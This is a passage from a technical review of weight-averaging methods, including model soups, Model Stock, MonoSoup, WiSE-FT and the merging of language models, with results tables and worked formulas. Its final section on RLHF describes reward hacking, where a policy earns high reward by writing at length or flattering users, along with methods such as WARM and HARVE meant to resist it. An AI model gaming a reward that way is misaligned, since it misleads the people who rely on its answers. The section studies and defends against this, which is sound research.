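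Bias and variance depend mostly on the data, so covariance is the easiest part to influence. Ramé and colleagues designed their soup, DiWA, to reduce it. The runs differ in learning rate, weight decay (a penalty on large weights), dropout (randomly switching off units during training), data order, image distortions and training length. The method works if all the runs start from the same weights and their settings vary only mildly. Otherwise, the locality term can outweigh the benefit.

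They tested DiWA on DomainBed, a benchmark that includes the image collections Cha and colleagues used to test SWAD, and again measured accuracy on styles left out of training. DiWA achieved the best results reported up to then on all the real-world collections, beating SWAD, which averages weights from a single run.

Ramé and colleagues also offer their account as a replacement for the explanation based on flatness. SAM, which seeks flat minima directly, does worse than weight averaging on unseen styles. Combining the two helps on familiar data but not on unseen styles. Both results are hard to explain if flatness makes averages robust.

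### Soups from one or two fine-tuned models

For a team with no other reason to run a large search, training dozens of copies takes a lot of compute for a gain of about half a point. Several methods try to get the same gain from fewer copies.

Model Stock needs two copies that differ only in their random seed. Jang and colleagues noticed that, within each layer, the updates of their 50 copies had nearly the same length ℓ, and every pair formed nearly the same angle φ. This pattern arises if every update is the sum of a common part and a random part, with the random parts at right angles to each other and to the common part. The squared length of the common part is then ℓ² cos φ, and that of each random part is ℓ²(1 − cos φ).

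The common part leads from the pretrained weights to the centre. Averaging two copies halves the squared length of the random part but leaves the common part as it is. The average therefore lies too far out from the pretrained weights, and moving it back a little brings it closer to the centre. For N copies, the best mixture is

t × average of the copies + (1 − t) × pretrained weights, with t = N cos φ / (1 + (N − 1) cos φ)

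For two copies with ℓ = 1 and an angle of 60°, the plain average has a squared distance of 0.25 from the centre. The formula gives t = ⅔, which reduces the squared distance to 0.17, the same as for a plain average of three copies. Model Stock calculates t separately for every layer and needs no held-out data.

With a larger version of CLIP, Model Stock reached 87.8% on ImageNet and 74.9% on the five shifted test sets. Jang and colleagues report that, on the smaller version, Model Stock did better than soups drawn from 48 fine-tuned models while using a twenty-fourth of the training.

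Buades and Lisani (2026), in *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging*, ran an independent test with two fine-tuned copies published by Jang and colleagues. For shifted data, they used three of the usual five test sets.

| Model | ImageNet (%) | Shifted data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained CLIP | 63.34 | 47.24 |
| Fine-tuned copy 1 | 78.20 | 41.29 |
| Fine-tuned copy 2 | 78.40 | 41.86 |
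| Plain average of the two copies | 78.97 | 43.58 |
| Mixture found by search | 79.46 | 47.49 |
| Model Stock | 79.67 | 48.85 |

Model Stock beat the plain average by 0.7 points on ImageNet and by more than 5 points on the shifted data. Most of this improvement seems to come from moving back towards the pretrained model, whichever formula sets the distance. The mixture found by search combined the same three sets of weights in the same proportions in every layer, and the search chose those proportions using held-out ImageNet photographs. This mixture achieved about 70% of Model Stock's gain over the plain average on ImageNet and 74% on the shifted data.

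The formula is less suitable for copies trained with different settings, because their updates don't all have the same length and angle. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues took the CLIP model that scored best on ImageNet, at 80.38%, and paired it with three others. The resulting Model Stock averages scored between 78.3% and 79.4%.

Their own method, MonoSoup, edits a single fine-tuned model. It works on the update of each layer, which is a matrix of weight changes:

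1. Use singular value decomposition to write the update as a sum of simple patterns, ordered from the strongest to the weakest. The strengths are the singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on.
2. Divide the patterns into a strong group and a weak group. The size k of the strong group is the effective rank, an estimate of how many patterns contribute substantially.
3. Calculate ρ = (σₖ₊₁/σ₁)², which is large if the weak patterns are nearly as strong as the strongest one, and c, the length of the weak part divided by the length of the whole update.
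4. Multiply the weak part by ρ + (1 − ρ)c and the strong part by 1 minus that number. Add both to the pretrained weights.

With ρ = 0.1 and c = 0.5, the factors are 0.55 for the weak part and 0.45 for the strong part. The factors always add up to 1, so the edit shrinks the whole update. MonoSoup is thus closely related to mixing a fine-tuned model with its starting point, except that the proportions differ between layers and between strong and weak patterns.

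The results don't support the paper's title. For the CLIP model with the best ImageNet accuracy, MonoSoup raised accuracy on shifted data from 47.96% to 48.94% and left ImageNet accuracy almost unchanged, at 80.34%. The greedy soup was more accurate on both, with 50.7% on shifted data and 81.0% on ImageNet. MonoSoup helped weak models more. For the model with the worst accuracy on shifted data, it raised that accuracy from 36.7% to 42.8% and ImageNet accuracy from 76.5% to 78.0%.

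Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also tested MonoSoup on Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model that they fine-tuned on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. MonoSoup scored about 1 point higher than ordinary fine-tuning on a school-mathematics test and about 1 to 2 points higher on harder versions of it. The paper also reports gains of 9.2 points on the harder versions, but these are relative to the model before fine-tuning. The improvement over ordinary fine-tuning is useful because MonoSoup needs no data or further training. The method suits someone who has downloaded a single fine-tuned model and can't make more.

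### Ingredients made with unlabelled data

Self-Soupervision, the method of Fuller and colleagues, gets its diversity from an extra stage of training without labels. Their earlier test used four ingredients, one for each of four learning methods. In their main comparison, they fine-tuned each of the four models at four learning rates, which gave 16 ingredients. The last stage still uses labels.

On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the uniform average of these 16 models was no better than a soup without the extra stage (79.09% compared with 79.12%). On artificially corrupted images, it scored 32.3%, compared with 30.9% for the soup without the extra stage and 31.4% for a soup whose models all came from the same unlabelled stage. That last soup contained at most four models, so part of the 0.9-point gap between it and the 16-model average may come from averaging more models rather than from using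 several learning methods.

The method is more useful if a team has unlabelled examples of the conditions that the model will meet. Fuller and colleagues ran the extra stage on corrupted images without labels, fine-tuned on ordinary labelled ones, and tested on different corrupted images. They used two collections with different kinds of corruption:

| Model | ImageNet-C (%) | LAION-C (%) |
|---|---|---|
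| Best ingredient, no corrupted images in training | 28.6 | 18.7 |
| Soup, no corrupted images in training | 32.3 | 22.9 |
| Best ingredient, with corrupted images | 31.4 | 23.4 |
| Soup, with corrupted images | 35.7 | 29.5 |

Corrupted images and averaging each added roughly 3 to 6 points, and their effects added up. Averaging across several unlabelled stages mattered less, because soups from a single unlabelled stage already reached 35.1% and 27.4%.

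Fuller and colleagues also ran one experiment without fine-tuning. They mixed six models trained without labels and classified each image by comparing it with its nearest neighbours among the training images. They chose the mixing coefficients without labels too, picking those that made the network's comparisons most clear-cut. On natural photographs, this beat full fine-tuning when there were fewer than 500 labelled examples.

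### Soups of language models

Ant Group, which develops the Ling language models, has tested soups in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that uses smaller amounts of better data. Longer mid-training eventually stops helping, so Huang and colleagues asked whether splitting the same compute across several shorter runs would help more.

Their method, Trajectory Soup, averages both along the runs and across them. Several branches start from one checkpoint and differ in data order, learning rate, batch size, learning-rate schedule or optimiser. The program ranks the checkpoints of each branch by held-out loss, averages the best K of them, and then averages the results for the N branches. In the quadratic approximation, the expected excess loss is

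B + V_within/(N × K_eff) + V_between/N

B is the loss from errors that averaging does not remove. V_within comes from the jitter of the weights during a run, and V_between from deviations that persist throughout a run. K_eff is smaller than K if the checkpoints' errors are correlated. Averaging more checkpoints from the same run never reduces V_between. For example, with B = 0.5, V_within = 2, V_between = 1 and independent jitter, averaging eight checkpoints from one run gives an excess loss of 1.75, while averaging four from each of two runs gives 1.25. But if the total budget is fixed, adding runs makes each one shorter, which can increase B.

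Huang and colleagues tested this with three branches of a model that uses 1.3 billion of its 7.9 billion weights for each token. In the equal-budget comparison, the three branches together trained on as many tokens as the single run. With the extra budget, each branch trained on 600 billion tokens, so the soup took three times as much training as the single run. The table gives the mean benchmark score after mid-training and after identical fine-tuning on instructions.

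| Method | After mid-training | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Average along the best single run | 68.55 | 61.11 |
| Soup of final checkpoints, equal budget | 68.43 | 61.05 |
| Soup of final checkpoints, extra budget | 68.67 | 61.23 |
| Trajectory Soup, equal budget | 68.72 | 61.39 |
| Trajectory Soup, extra budget | 68.96 | 61.52 |

At equal budget, Trajectory Soup gained 0.17 points after mid-training and 0.28 after fine-tuning. Differences this small could partly reflect selection, because each row shows the best of several configurations. The order was the same for a smaller model, which scored 49.55 with the single run, 49.64 at equal budget and 50.07 with extra budget. This consistency is better evidence than any single difference, but it supports only the claim that several runs are at least as good a use of the compute as one long run that has stopped improving.

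More branches helped, with diminishing returns. With full-length branches, the best score rose from 68.79 for two to 69.08 for five. The best soups contained about 10 to 16 checkpoints in total, and including more made them worse. Weighting checkpoints equally did slightly better than three schemes that weighted them by rank, and taking the same number from each branch did better than taking the best checkpoints overall. Choosing the last checkpoints of each branch instead of those with the lowest loss lowered the score from 68.96 to 68.35, a larger effect than the choice between one run and several.

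### Models with different skills

All the ingredients so far were trained for the same purpose. Their updates share a useful part, and the differences between them are mostly noise, which averaging reduces. If the models were trained for different purposes, the differences contain what each model has learned.

In a simple example, two weights both start at 0. One skill requires the first weight to be 1, and another requires the second weight to be 1. The two fine-tuned models are then (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (½, ½), which moves each weight only halfway to the value required. Adding the two updates gives (1, 1), which has both skills. But if the second skill also requires the first weight to be −1, the updates conflict, and neither averaging nor adding can fully preserve both skills because no value of that weight suits both.

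Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, tested merging on models that nobody had trained for that purpose. They took four open language models with 3 to 8 billion weights, two from the Llama family and two from the Qwen family. For each, they collected 12 publicly available versions fine-tuned for varied purposes. They merged random selections of 2 to 12 versions with six methods and measured the average score on 16 general benchmarks.

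Only a quarter of the fine-tuned versions scored higher than the model they came from. Task Arithmetic, which adds the updates together as in the example, was the only merging method that gave a clear and reliable gain. The table shows its results, averaged over the four models.

| Versions merged | Merges that beat the original model | Mean change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no merging) | 25% | −1.11 |
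| 2 | 49% | −0.02 |
| 4 | 88% | +0.50 |
| 6 | 100% | +0.74 |
| 12 | 100% | +1.02 |

Versions that are mostly worse than the original therefore still share something useful, although merging twelve of them raises the average score by only about 1 point. TIES, which drops small changes and those whose sign differs from the majority's, raised the score by 0.13 points with twelve versions. Two methods that reshape the updates using singular value decomposition lowered it by 2.4 and 5.4 points. Hitit and colleagues attribute the damage to how far these methods move the weights from the original model.

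Model Stock also gained only 0.13, because its formula stays close to the original model when the updates are nearly at right angles to each other, as they tend to be for models with different purposes. If cos φ is 0.05, two models give t ≈ 0.1, so the result is 90% original model. The formula treats everything that the models don't share as noise, which is reasonable for copies that differ only in their seed but discards most of what specialised models have learned.

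Hitit and colleagues also report that Task Arithmetic beat the best fine-tuned version for three of the four original models. This comparison is unreliable because, in the same table, between 17% and 75% of the individual versions score higher than the one listed as the best. This problem doesn't affect the comparison with the original models.

They did not test plain soups, so the study can't show how much worse averaging would have been than adding. It also doesn't contradict the results for soups, because a soup's ingredients share one task. Developers who merge specialised models usually want to keep several skills in a single network rather than improve on every ingredient. Hitit and colleagues cite earlier work, including a 2025 report by the developer Cohere, in which merged models kept much of their ingredients' performance in each area but did not surpass it.

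## Mixing a fine-tuned model with its starting point

A team with only one fine-tuned model can average it with the pretrained model it came from. The pretrained model is usually less accurate on the target task but often performs better on unfamiliar data. Mixing their weights can recover much of the performance that fine-tuning lost, as long as the pretrained model performed well to begin with.

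### What fine-tuning can lose

When Wortsman and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned all the layers of CLIP on ImageNet, its accuracy there rose from 76.6% to 86.2%, but its average accuracy on five shifted test sets fell from 73.3% to 68.6%. Of these sets, accuracy rose from 70.5% to 76.8% on ImageNet-V2, which consists of new photographs collected in the same way as the originals, but fell from 77.6% to 65.4% on ImageNet-A, which consists of photographs that an older classifier got wrong.

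Accuracy on the target data is a poor guide to such losses, as it is for the models averaged in a soup. Two runs of a smaller CLIP model with different learning rates differed by only 0.3 percentage points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points on shifted data.

The loss can also appear late in a run. Onda, Bailey and Farrell (2026), in *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned image-and-text models on 200 kinds of bird and tested them on 348 other kinds. One test was to match photographs with descriptions that left out the bird's name. Fine-tuning on names alone first raised this held-out score from about 13.9% to a peak of at least 15.6%, but almost all of the gain was gone by the checkpoint that recognised the training birds best. Across many runs, held-out performance fell more when the weights moved farther after the peak,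 which is a reason to try moving them part of the way back.

Fine-tuning doesn't always do this kind of damage. Gündüz (2026), in *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution*, fine-tuned two speech recognisers of different designs on the same Kazakh recordings. On speech from outside the training pool, the word error rate (mistakes per 100 words) rose by 2.23 points for one and fell by 3.46 for the other. So it makes sense to test the pretrained and fine-tuned models on data from both inside and outside the training pool before mixing their weights.

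### The procedure

WiSE-FT, short for weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning, works as follows:

1. Keep a copy of the pretrained weights θ₀.
2. Fine-tune as usual to get θ₁.
3. Mix the two sets of weights at λ = 0, 0.05, 0.1 and so on up to 1.
4. Measure every mixture on held-out target data and, if possible, on shifted data.
5. Plot target accuracy against shifted accuracy. The mixtures form a curve that runs from the pretrained model to the fine-tuned one.
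6. Choose a point on the curve.

The pretrained model needs a final layer that can already attempt the task. CLIP has one because its text component can turn class names into a classifier. For models without one, *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) first trains only a new final layer, then fine-tunes the whole model, and mixes the weights from the two stages.

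Wortsman and colleagues measured these accuracies for the larger CLIP model, in per cent:

| λ | ImageNet | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pretrained) | 76.6 | 73.3 |
| 0.25 | 84.2 | 77.1 |
| 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 |
| 0.75 | 87.0 | 74.1 |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 86.2 | 68.6 |

The mixture at λ = 0.5 beat the fine-tuned model by 0.6 points on ImageNet and by 8.3 points on the shifted data. It also beat the pretrained model by 3.6 points on the shifted data. Lowering the learning rate, training for fewer epochs or stopping early all gave models below this curve, and each new setting required a separate training run. An ensemble of the two models produced a similarly good curve but took twice as much computation to run.

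### Why a mixture can beat both models

The effect is easiest to understand when fine-tuning changes only the final layer, because mixing the weights then averages the two models' scores. When the models disagree, the mixed model makes the same prediction as the more confident one.

For example, suppose that on a photograph the fine-tuned model scores the right class 4 points above the wrong one, while the pretrained model scores it 1 point below. The average then scores the right class 1.5 points above the wrong one. On a sketch, the fine-tuned model scores the right class 1 point below the wrong one and the pretrained model scores it 3 points above, so the average scores it 1 point above. The mixture classifies both images correctly, although each model alone gets one wrong.

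This requires each model to be more confident on the data it handles better. Wortsman and colleagues found this pattern in CLIP. The gap between the highest and second-highest scores was larger for the fine-tuned model on ImageNet and for the pretrained model on shifted data. When the two disagreed, the pretrained model's answer prevailed more often on every shifted test set except ImageNet-V2, which closely resembles ImageNet.

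When all layers are fine-tuned, the mixture's scores are no longer an exact average of the two models' scores, but there was still no barrier for CLIP. Every mixture's accuracy was at least the weighted average of the two models' accuracies, on ImageNet and on the five shifted sets.

### Mixing compared with a penalty on distance

Another way to stay close to the pretrained model is to penalise distance from it during fine-tuning. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *RoFt-Mol*, compare mixing with such a penalty, called L2-SP, which adds

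½d × ‖θ − θ₀‖²

to the training loss. The number d sets the strength of the penalty.

A quadratic loss shows how the two methods differ. In a direction with curvature h, the loss is ½h(θ − θ₁)², where θ₁ is the point that unpenalised fine-tuning reaches. At the minimum of the loss plus the penalty, the two slopes cancel:

h(θ − θ₁) + d(θ − θ₀) = 0

which gives

θ = θ₀ + h/(h + d) × (θ₁ − θ₀)

The penalty therefore keeps a share h/(h + d) of the fine-tuning update. With d = 1, it keeps 90% of the update in a direction with curvature 9, 50% where the curvature is 1, and 10% where it is 1/9. It keeps most of the update in high-curvature directions, which matter most for the target loss, whereas mixing keeps the same share λ in every direction.

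If fine-tuning moved the weights by 1 in each of these three directions, the penalised solution has a target loss 0.215 above the minimum. A mixture at the same distance from the pretrained weights (λ ≈ 0.6) has a target loss 0.82 above the minimum. In this simple model, the penalty always gives the lowest possible target loss at a given distance.

Layer-wise methods are meant to gain some of this advantage without retraining. LiNeS shrinks the fine-tuning changes most in the early layers, which tend to hold general features, and least in the late ones. MonoSoup also varies the proportions between layers.

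Jain, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaWiSE*, fit a separate coefficient for each of the 499 blocks of weights in a model of sound, images and text. They prove that if the loss is quadratic and the blocks don't interact, using a single coefficient raises the loss by an amount that depends on how far apart the blocks' best values are, weighted by curvature. For example, if the best values for two blocks are 0.2 and 0.8, and the loss has a curvature of 1 in each coefficient, using 0.5 for both raises the loss by ½(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.09.

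In their experiments, the separate coefficients beat a fixed blend of the same two checkpoints on 25 of 36 measures. Both checkpoints were fine-tuned models, one of them trained with a method that limits forgetting, so the result only indirectly supports layer-wise mixing with a pretrained model. The method also needs data that represent the abilities to preserve. Jain and colleagues fitted the coefficients partly on stored examples of earlier tasks. Fitting them only on target data would favour the target task without accounting for the shift.

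Experiments do not consistently favour the penalty, despite its advantage in the quadratic model. In Wortsman and colleagues' tests on CLIP, no penalty strength matched the best curve from mixing. Liu and colleagues tested models that predict the properties of molecules. For models pretrained without labels, mixing worked well for classification but poorly for predicting numbers, where L2-SP did better. One likely reason is that a classifier only has to rank the right answer first, while a small shift in the network's internal values directly changes a numerical prediction. The mixtures in that study also kept the final layer from fine-tuning, which had not been trained on the mixed network's internal values.

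It may also be better to limit how much a model's outputs change than how far its weights move. In *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval*, Oyama, Lienhart and Satoh (2026) fine-tuned a model that finds videos from text descriptions to better distinguish actions such as pushing and pulling. Across 28 variants, performance on general searches depended on how close the outputs stayed to the original model's, rather than on how far the weights moved. L2-SP preserved less of this performance than a penalty on changes in the outputs.

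The original model ranked the right video first in 58.4% of general searches. Training without any penalty lowered this to 50.1% when all weights of the language model could change, and to 54.7% with LoRA, which trains only a small added change to some of the weights. The full method, which used LoRA and the output penalty, kept the figure at 58.4%. On a difficult test that included a reversed copy of every clip, the score rose from 55.5% to 63.2%.

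Oyama and colleagues trained the model without their method's output penalty, then mixed its weights with the original ones. This gave roughly the same balance of general and specialised performance as the penalty, which does this in one run without a search for λ. Mixing is more useful when the fine-tuned model already exists or when training it again would take too much compute.

An exponential moving average that starts at the pretrained weights can do the mixing during training. After T updates, the pretrained weights still make up a share βᵀ of the average. The average is therefore exactly a WiSE-FT mixture, with λ = 1 − βᵀ, of the pretrained model and a moving average corrected to remove its starting weights. Keeping some of the starting weights can therefore make a fine-tuned model more robust, although it harms an average that starts from random weights.

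### When the pretrained model is weak

Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling*, tested mixing on tasks where the pretrained model was strong and on one where it was weak. They fine-tuned a smaller CLIP model on one style of image from DomainNet, a set of images of everyday objects in several styles, and tested it on the other styles. They also fine-tuned it on iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, and tested it on photographs from cameras at new locations.

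The table compares their results with two from Wortsman and colleagues, including one on satellite images. Each cell gives the target score followed by the score on shifted data. The iWildCam scores are F1 scores, which account for both missed animals and false identifications. The others are accuracies.

| Task | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | Mixture, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet, trained on photographs (2025) | 86.1 / 65.8 | 91.6 / 60.2 | 92.0 / 68.9 |
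| DomainNet, trained on sketches (2025) | 65.4 / 72.8 | 80.7 / 62.4 | 80.4 / 75.2 |
| iWildCam (2025) | 11.5 / 12.7 | 46.5 / 36.4 | 38.6 / 31.1 |
| iWildCam (2021) | 15.1 / 15.5 | 52.1 / 39.9 | 55.8 / 46.1 |
| Satellite images (2021) | 28.0 / 23.8 | 73.3 / 46.0 | 73.0 / 49.5 |

On DomainNet, mixing a model fine-tuned on sketches with its starting point raised accuracy on the other styles by 12.8 points and lowered accuracy on sketches by only 0.3. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues propose a more elaborate training method, which reached 75.3% on the other styles and 77.0% on sketches. Plain fine-tuning followed by mixing did about as well on the other styles and 3.4 points better on sketches.

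On iWildCam in 2025, the same recipe lowered both scores. The mixture scored 38.6 on the target, well above 29.0, the average of the two models' scores, so there was no barrier in the usual sense. But the pretrained model was so poor that moving halfway towards it lost more than mixing gained. With LoRA there was also a barrier. The fine-tuned model scored 49.7 on the target, but the mixture scored only 22.4, below the two models' average of 30.6.

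In the 2021 result on iWildCam, by contrast, mixing raised the score on new locations by 6.2 points even though the pretrained model was almost as weak. Wortsman and colleagues generally used a larger CLIP model, and the training settings differed too. A pretrained model can also have useful internal features and still score low if its main weakness is in the final layer built from the class names. A weak pretrained model therefore suggests that mixing may fail, but does not prove that it will. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues reported only λ = 0.5, so a mixture closer to the fine-tuned model might still have helped.

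The pretrained model is even less useful if it performs at chance. On Camelyon, where the task is to recognise tumour tissue in microscope images, *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* reports that pretrained CLIP has an accuracy of 50.5% on target data and 51.6% on shifted data, when guessing between the two answers would give 50%.

Mixing also failed in speech recognition, though the failure was limited in scope. Gündüz fine-tuned Whisper large-v3, a speech recogniser from OpenAI, on 875 hours of Turkish and mixed it with the original at λ = 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. On the main held-out set, the error rate rose steadily as the original model's share of the mix increased. The unmixed fine-tuned model was best, with an error rate of 17.01% compared with 20.28% for the original.

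That held-out set came from a corpus that also supplied 184 hours of the training data. The original model was weaker on it, and fine-tuning had prepared the new model for this kind of speech, so there was little to gain from mixing the two. The result shows that mixing can't be expected to help on data resembling the training set, but not how the same mixtures would do on unfamiliar recordings.

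An earlier Turkish experiment shows why the pretrained weights have to be part of the mixture. Gündüz averaged two fine-tuned versions of a smaller Whisper model and tested the result on 100 sentences under 20 sound conditions, including background noise and compression. The average had an error rate of 13.13%, compared with 13.11% and 13.49% for the two versions and 10.92% for the original model. Both fine-tuned versions had lost some of the same ability, so averaging them couldn't restore it.

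Even with a strong pretrained model, mixing may not help if fine-tuning has moved the weights out of that model's low-loss region. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) fine-tunes CLIP on partly masked images and finds that intermediate values of λ are not close to the best for the resulting model. The paper suggests that the model's weights may have left the region that ordinary fine-tuned models share with the pretrained one.

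### Choosing λ

Wortsman and colleagues recommend λ = 0.5 if nothing is known about the shift. For their two main CLIP models, the best λ improved average accuracy on shifted data by at most half a percentage point over this default. The default worked less well for some other models. For ALIGN, it lowered ImageNet accuracy from 88.2% to 86.3%. For BASIC-L, another model of images and text, it gave 83.4% accuracy on shifted data, below the pretrained model's 84.1%.

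The best λ also depends on the amount of fine-tuning data. When Wortsman and colleagues trained a final layer on one example per class, the pretrained model was better than the fine-tuned one, and small values of λ worked best. With more examples, the best λ was higher.

A team without shifted data can still measure how much target accuracy each mixture gives up. One simple rule is to set an acceptable loss, such as one percentage point, and choose the smallest λ that stays within it. Applying this rule to the published ImageNet results gives the following choices, with accuracies in per cent:

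| Model | ImageNet, fine-tuned | Chosen λ | ImageNet, mixture | Shifted data, mixture | Shifted data, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, larger | 86.2 | 0.35 | 85.7 | 77.4 | 77.4 |
| CLIP, smaller | 81.3 | 0.40 | 80.5 | 63.5 | 63.5 |
| ALIGN | 88.2 | 0.65 | 87.5 | 78.0 | 78.4 |

The rule comes within 0.4 points of the best shifted accuracy for all three models without using any shifted data. If it allowed no loss, it would choose λ = 0.85 for ALIGN, and shifted accuracy would be only 76.7%. The rule would also have rejected λ = 0.5 in the 2025 iWildCam experiment, because the target score fell by almost 8 points. But three similar models on the same test sets are limited evidence, and the rule assumes that moving towards the pretrained model is worthwhile.

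Checking that assumption requires data from a source not used in training. Held-out data from the training sources isn't enough, as Gündüz found when comparing speech models. On 120 clips from the kinds of recordings used in training, a fine-tuned model had a lower error rate than the original (7.52% compared with 8.00%), but on the independent test with 20 sound conditions, its error rate was higher (12.24% compared with 10.92%). Choosing λ on the first set would have favoured the fine-tuned model and hidden its higher error rate on the independent test. The independent data don't have to match exactly the data the model will eventually be used on, but they should differ from the training data in some of the same ways.

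Some papers choose λ on the same benchmarks they use to report their results. Wortsman and colleagues give results for both λ = 0.5 and an "optimal" λ, but they pick the optimal value separately for each test set. No single model achieves all the "optimal" accuracies, so the results for λ = 0.5 summarize the method more fairly.

Xue and Xu (2026), in *ZooClaw-FashionSigLIP2*, use one λ throughout, but they also choose it on the evaluation benchmarks. They tried ten values for their model, which finds clothing from text descriptions, and kept the one with the largest minimum lead over two baseline models across all the benchmarks. They argue that the risk of overfitting is minimal because λ is a single number and the two models being mixed are fixed.

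That argument is reasonable for random noise, since neighbouring mixtures behave alike and trying ten of them gives little chance of a lucky result. But the choice also uses information about the shift that a team facing new data wouldn't have. On Fashion200k, a public collection that Xue and Xu use to test for distribution shift, the final model found 28.6% of the relevant items in its top ten results, compared with 26.1% for the pretrained model and 28.3% for the strongest competitor. The choice of λ is unlikely to explain the whole 2.5-point gain over the pretrained model, but it could easily account for the 0.3-point lead over the competitor. Choosing λ on separate queries would remove the bias from noise, and choosing it on a different collection would also show how well the choice carries over to a new shift.

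## Averaging when training on rewards and preferences

Developers also train language models to give answers that people prefer. No formula measures this preference directly, so training has to optimise a learned substitute for human judgement, and a model can score much higher on the substitute without giving answers that people like more. Researchers have tried averaging the weights of the substitute, of the reference model that limits how fast the trained model changes, and of the finished model.

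### Rewards, policies and reward hacking

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts with a language model that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers. People, or another language model, compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. The developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a single number. If y⁺ is the preferred answer to a prompt x and y⁻ the rejected one, the loss is

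−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference into a probability. A difference of 2 means that the first answer is better with a probability of 0.88.

The language model that learns from these rewards is the policy. It writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training program changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Most methods subtract a penalty for drifting from a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the starting weights. The policy then maximises the average of

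r(x, y) − κ × log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the policy and the reference give to the answer, and κ is the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved.

Reward hacking means getting high rewards without giving better answers, for example by writing at length or flattering the user. It resembles overfitting in that the reward and the real quality rise together at first, but later the quality falls while the reward keeps rising. One cause is distribution shift, because the policy's answers become less like those the reward model was trained on. Another is noise in the comparisons. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained this way, labellers agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. Weight averages have helped image classifiers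 with both shifted data and wrong labels, which made them natural to try on reward models.

### Averaging reward models

In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) averaged the weights of several reward models. All the models started from the same fine-tuning run of a language model, some from different checkpoints, and shared the same pretrained final layer. Their training differed in data order, learning rate and dropout. There was no barrier between the resulting models. Averaging two checkpoints from a single reward-model training run worked less well because they were too similar.

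The paper also suggests why a weight average might resist noisy labels better than an ensemble does. Suppose a reward model has two layers, one that detects features of an answer and one that sets how much each feature counts. Each run learns a given feature with probability p, and a run that misses it has a zero in both layers. In an ensemble of many runs, the feature's influence is p. Averaging the weights instead multiplies the feature's weight in each layer by p, so its influence is p². A feature that 90% of runs learn then has an influence of 0.81 and one that 10% learn has 0.01, a ratio of 81, compared with 9 in the ensemble.

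Features that help a model memorise wrong labels tend to differ between runs, so averaging suppresses them. This argument depends on the assumptions that the features don't overlap and that the number of runs is very large. By the same argument, averaging would also suppress a useful feature that appears in few runs.

Ramé and colleagues tested this by training two reward models on data with 25% of the labels swapped. The weight average reproduced far fewer of the swapped labels than the ensemble did. It was slightly worse on the correctly labelled training examples, about equal or better on held-out ones, and slightly better on summaries from other language models, where all the accuracies were within about one percentage point of each other.

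The gains were larger when the reward models guided the training of a policy that summarised online posts. A large language model, PaLM-L, provided the preference labels and judged the final summaries. After 3,500 steps with an average of six reward models, the policy's summaries beat those of the starting model in 99.8% of comparisons. They won 79.4% of comparisons with a policy trained for 3,000 steps on the best single reward model. Averaging ten models delayed the decline in quality but didn't raise the peak, perhaps because the four extra models were less accurate.

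The comparison with ensembles is limited because Ramé and colleagues only had enough compute for an ensemble of two. An average of two reward models did better than that ensemble, as scored by a larger reward model that was not used in training. Using PaLM-L for both labelling and judging is a more serious limitation. This design can detect a policy that exploits errors in the reward model, but not one that exploits differences between PaLM-L's preferences and those of humans.

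Averaging can't remove a weakness that all the reward models share. Ramé and colleagues note that if every model relies on the length of a summary, the average will too. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) studied ensembles of reward models and found many cases of reward hacking in which all the members made the same error. Members with separate pretraining were more diverse and generalised better than members that differed only in fine-tuning. Weight averaging needs shared pretraining, so it has to use the less diverse kind. An ensemble can also flag answers on which its members disagree, which a single averaged model can't do.

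Shared weaknesses remain a problem. *HARVE* (2026) tests eight reward models on 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and a hacked one, and reports severe failures on some of its 13 types of hacking. Its method finds the directions in the network's internal values that go with hacking and removes them from the final layer, without retraining. *RRM*, by Liu et al., instead changes the training data so that irrelevant features no longer predict which answer wins. This raised a reward model's accuracy on a standard benchmark from 80.61% to 84.15%. Both methods target features that every run is likely to learn, which averaging does not remove. *UMM-RM* (2025) is closer to averaging, since it expands a reward model into several experts and then merges them.

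### A reference that moves

A fixed reference limits the policy's total distance from its starting point. If κ is large, the policy soon stops improving, and if κ is small, it can learn to hack the reward. *WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) replaced the fixed reference with an exponential moving average of the policy's own weights, usually with β = 0.99. This reference starts from the same weights but follows the policy, so the penalty limits how fast the policy moves instead of how far it can go.

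To see the difference in a single weight, suppose that the reward always pushes it in one direction with a gradient of 1, the learning rate is 0.01, and the KL divergence is ½d², where d is the distance from the reference. With κ = 1 and a fixed reference, the weight stops at distance 1, where the penalty cancels the push. With a moving reference and β = 0.99, the gap between the weight and its average settles at 0.5, and both keep moving by 0.005 per step. After 1,000 steps, the weight is about 5 units from its starting point.

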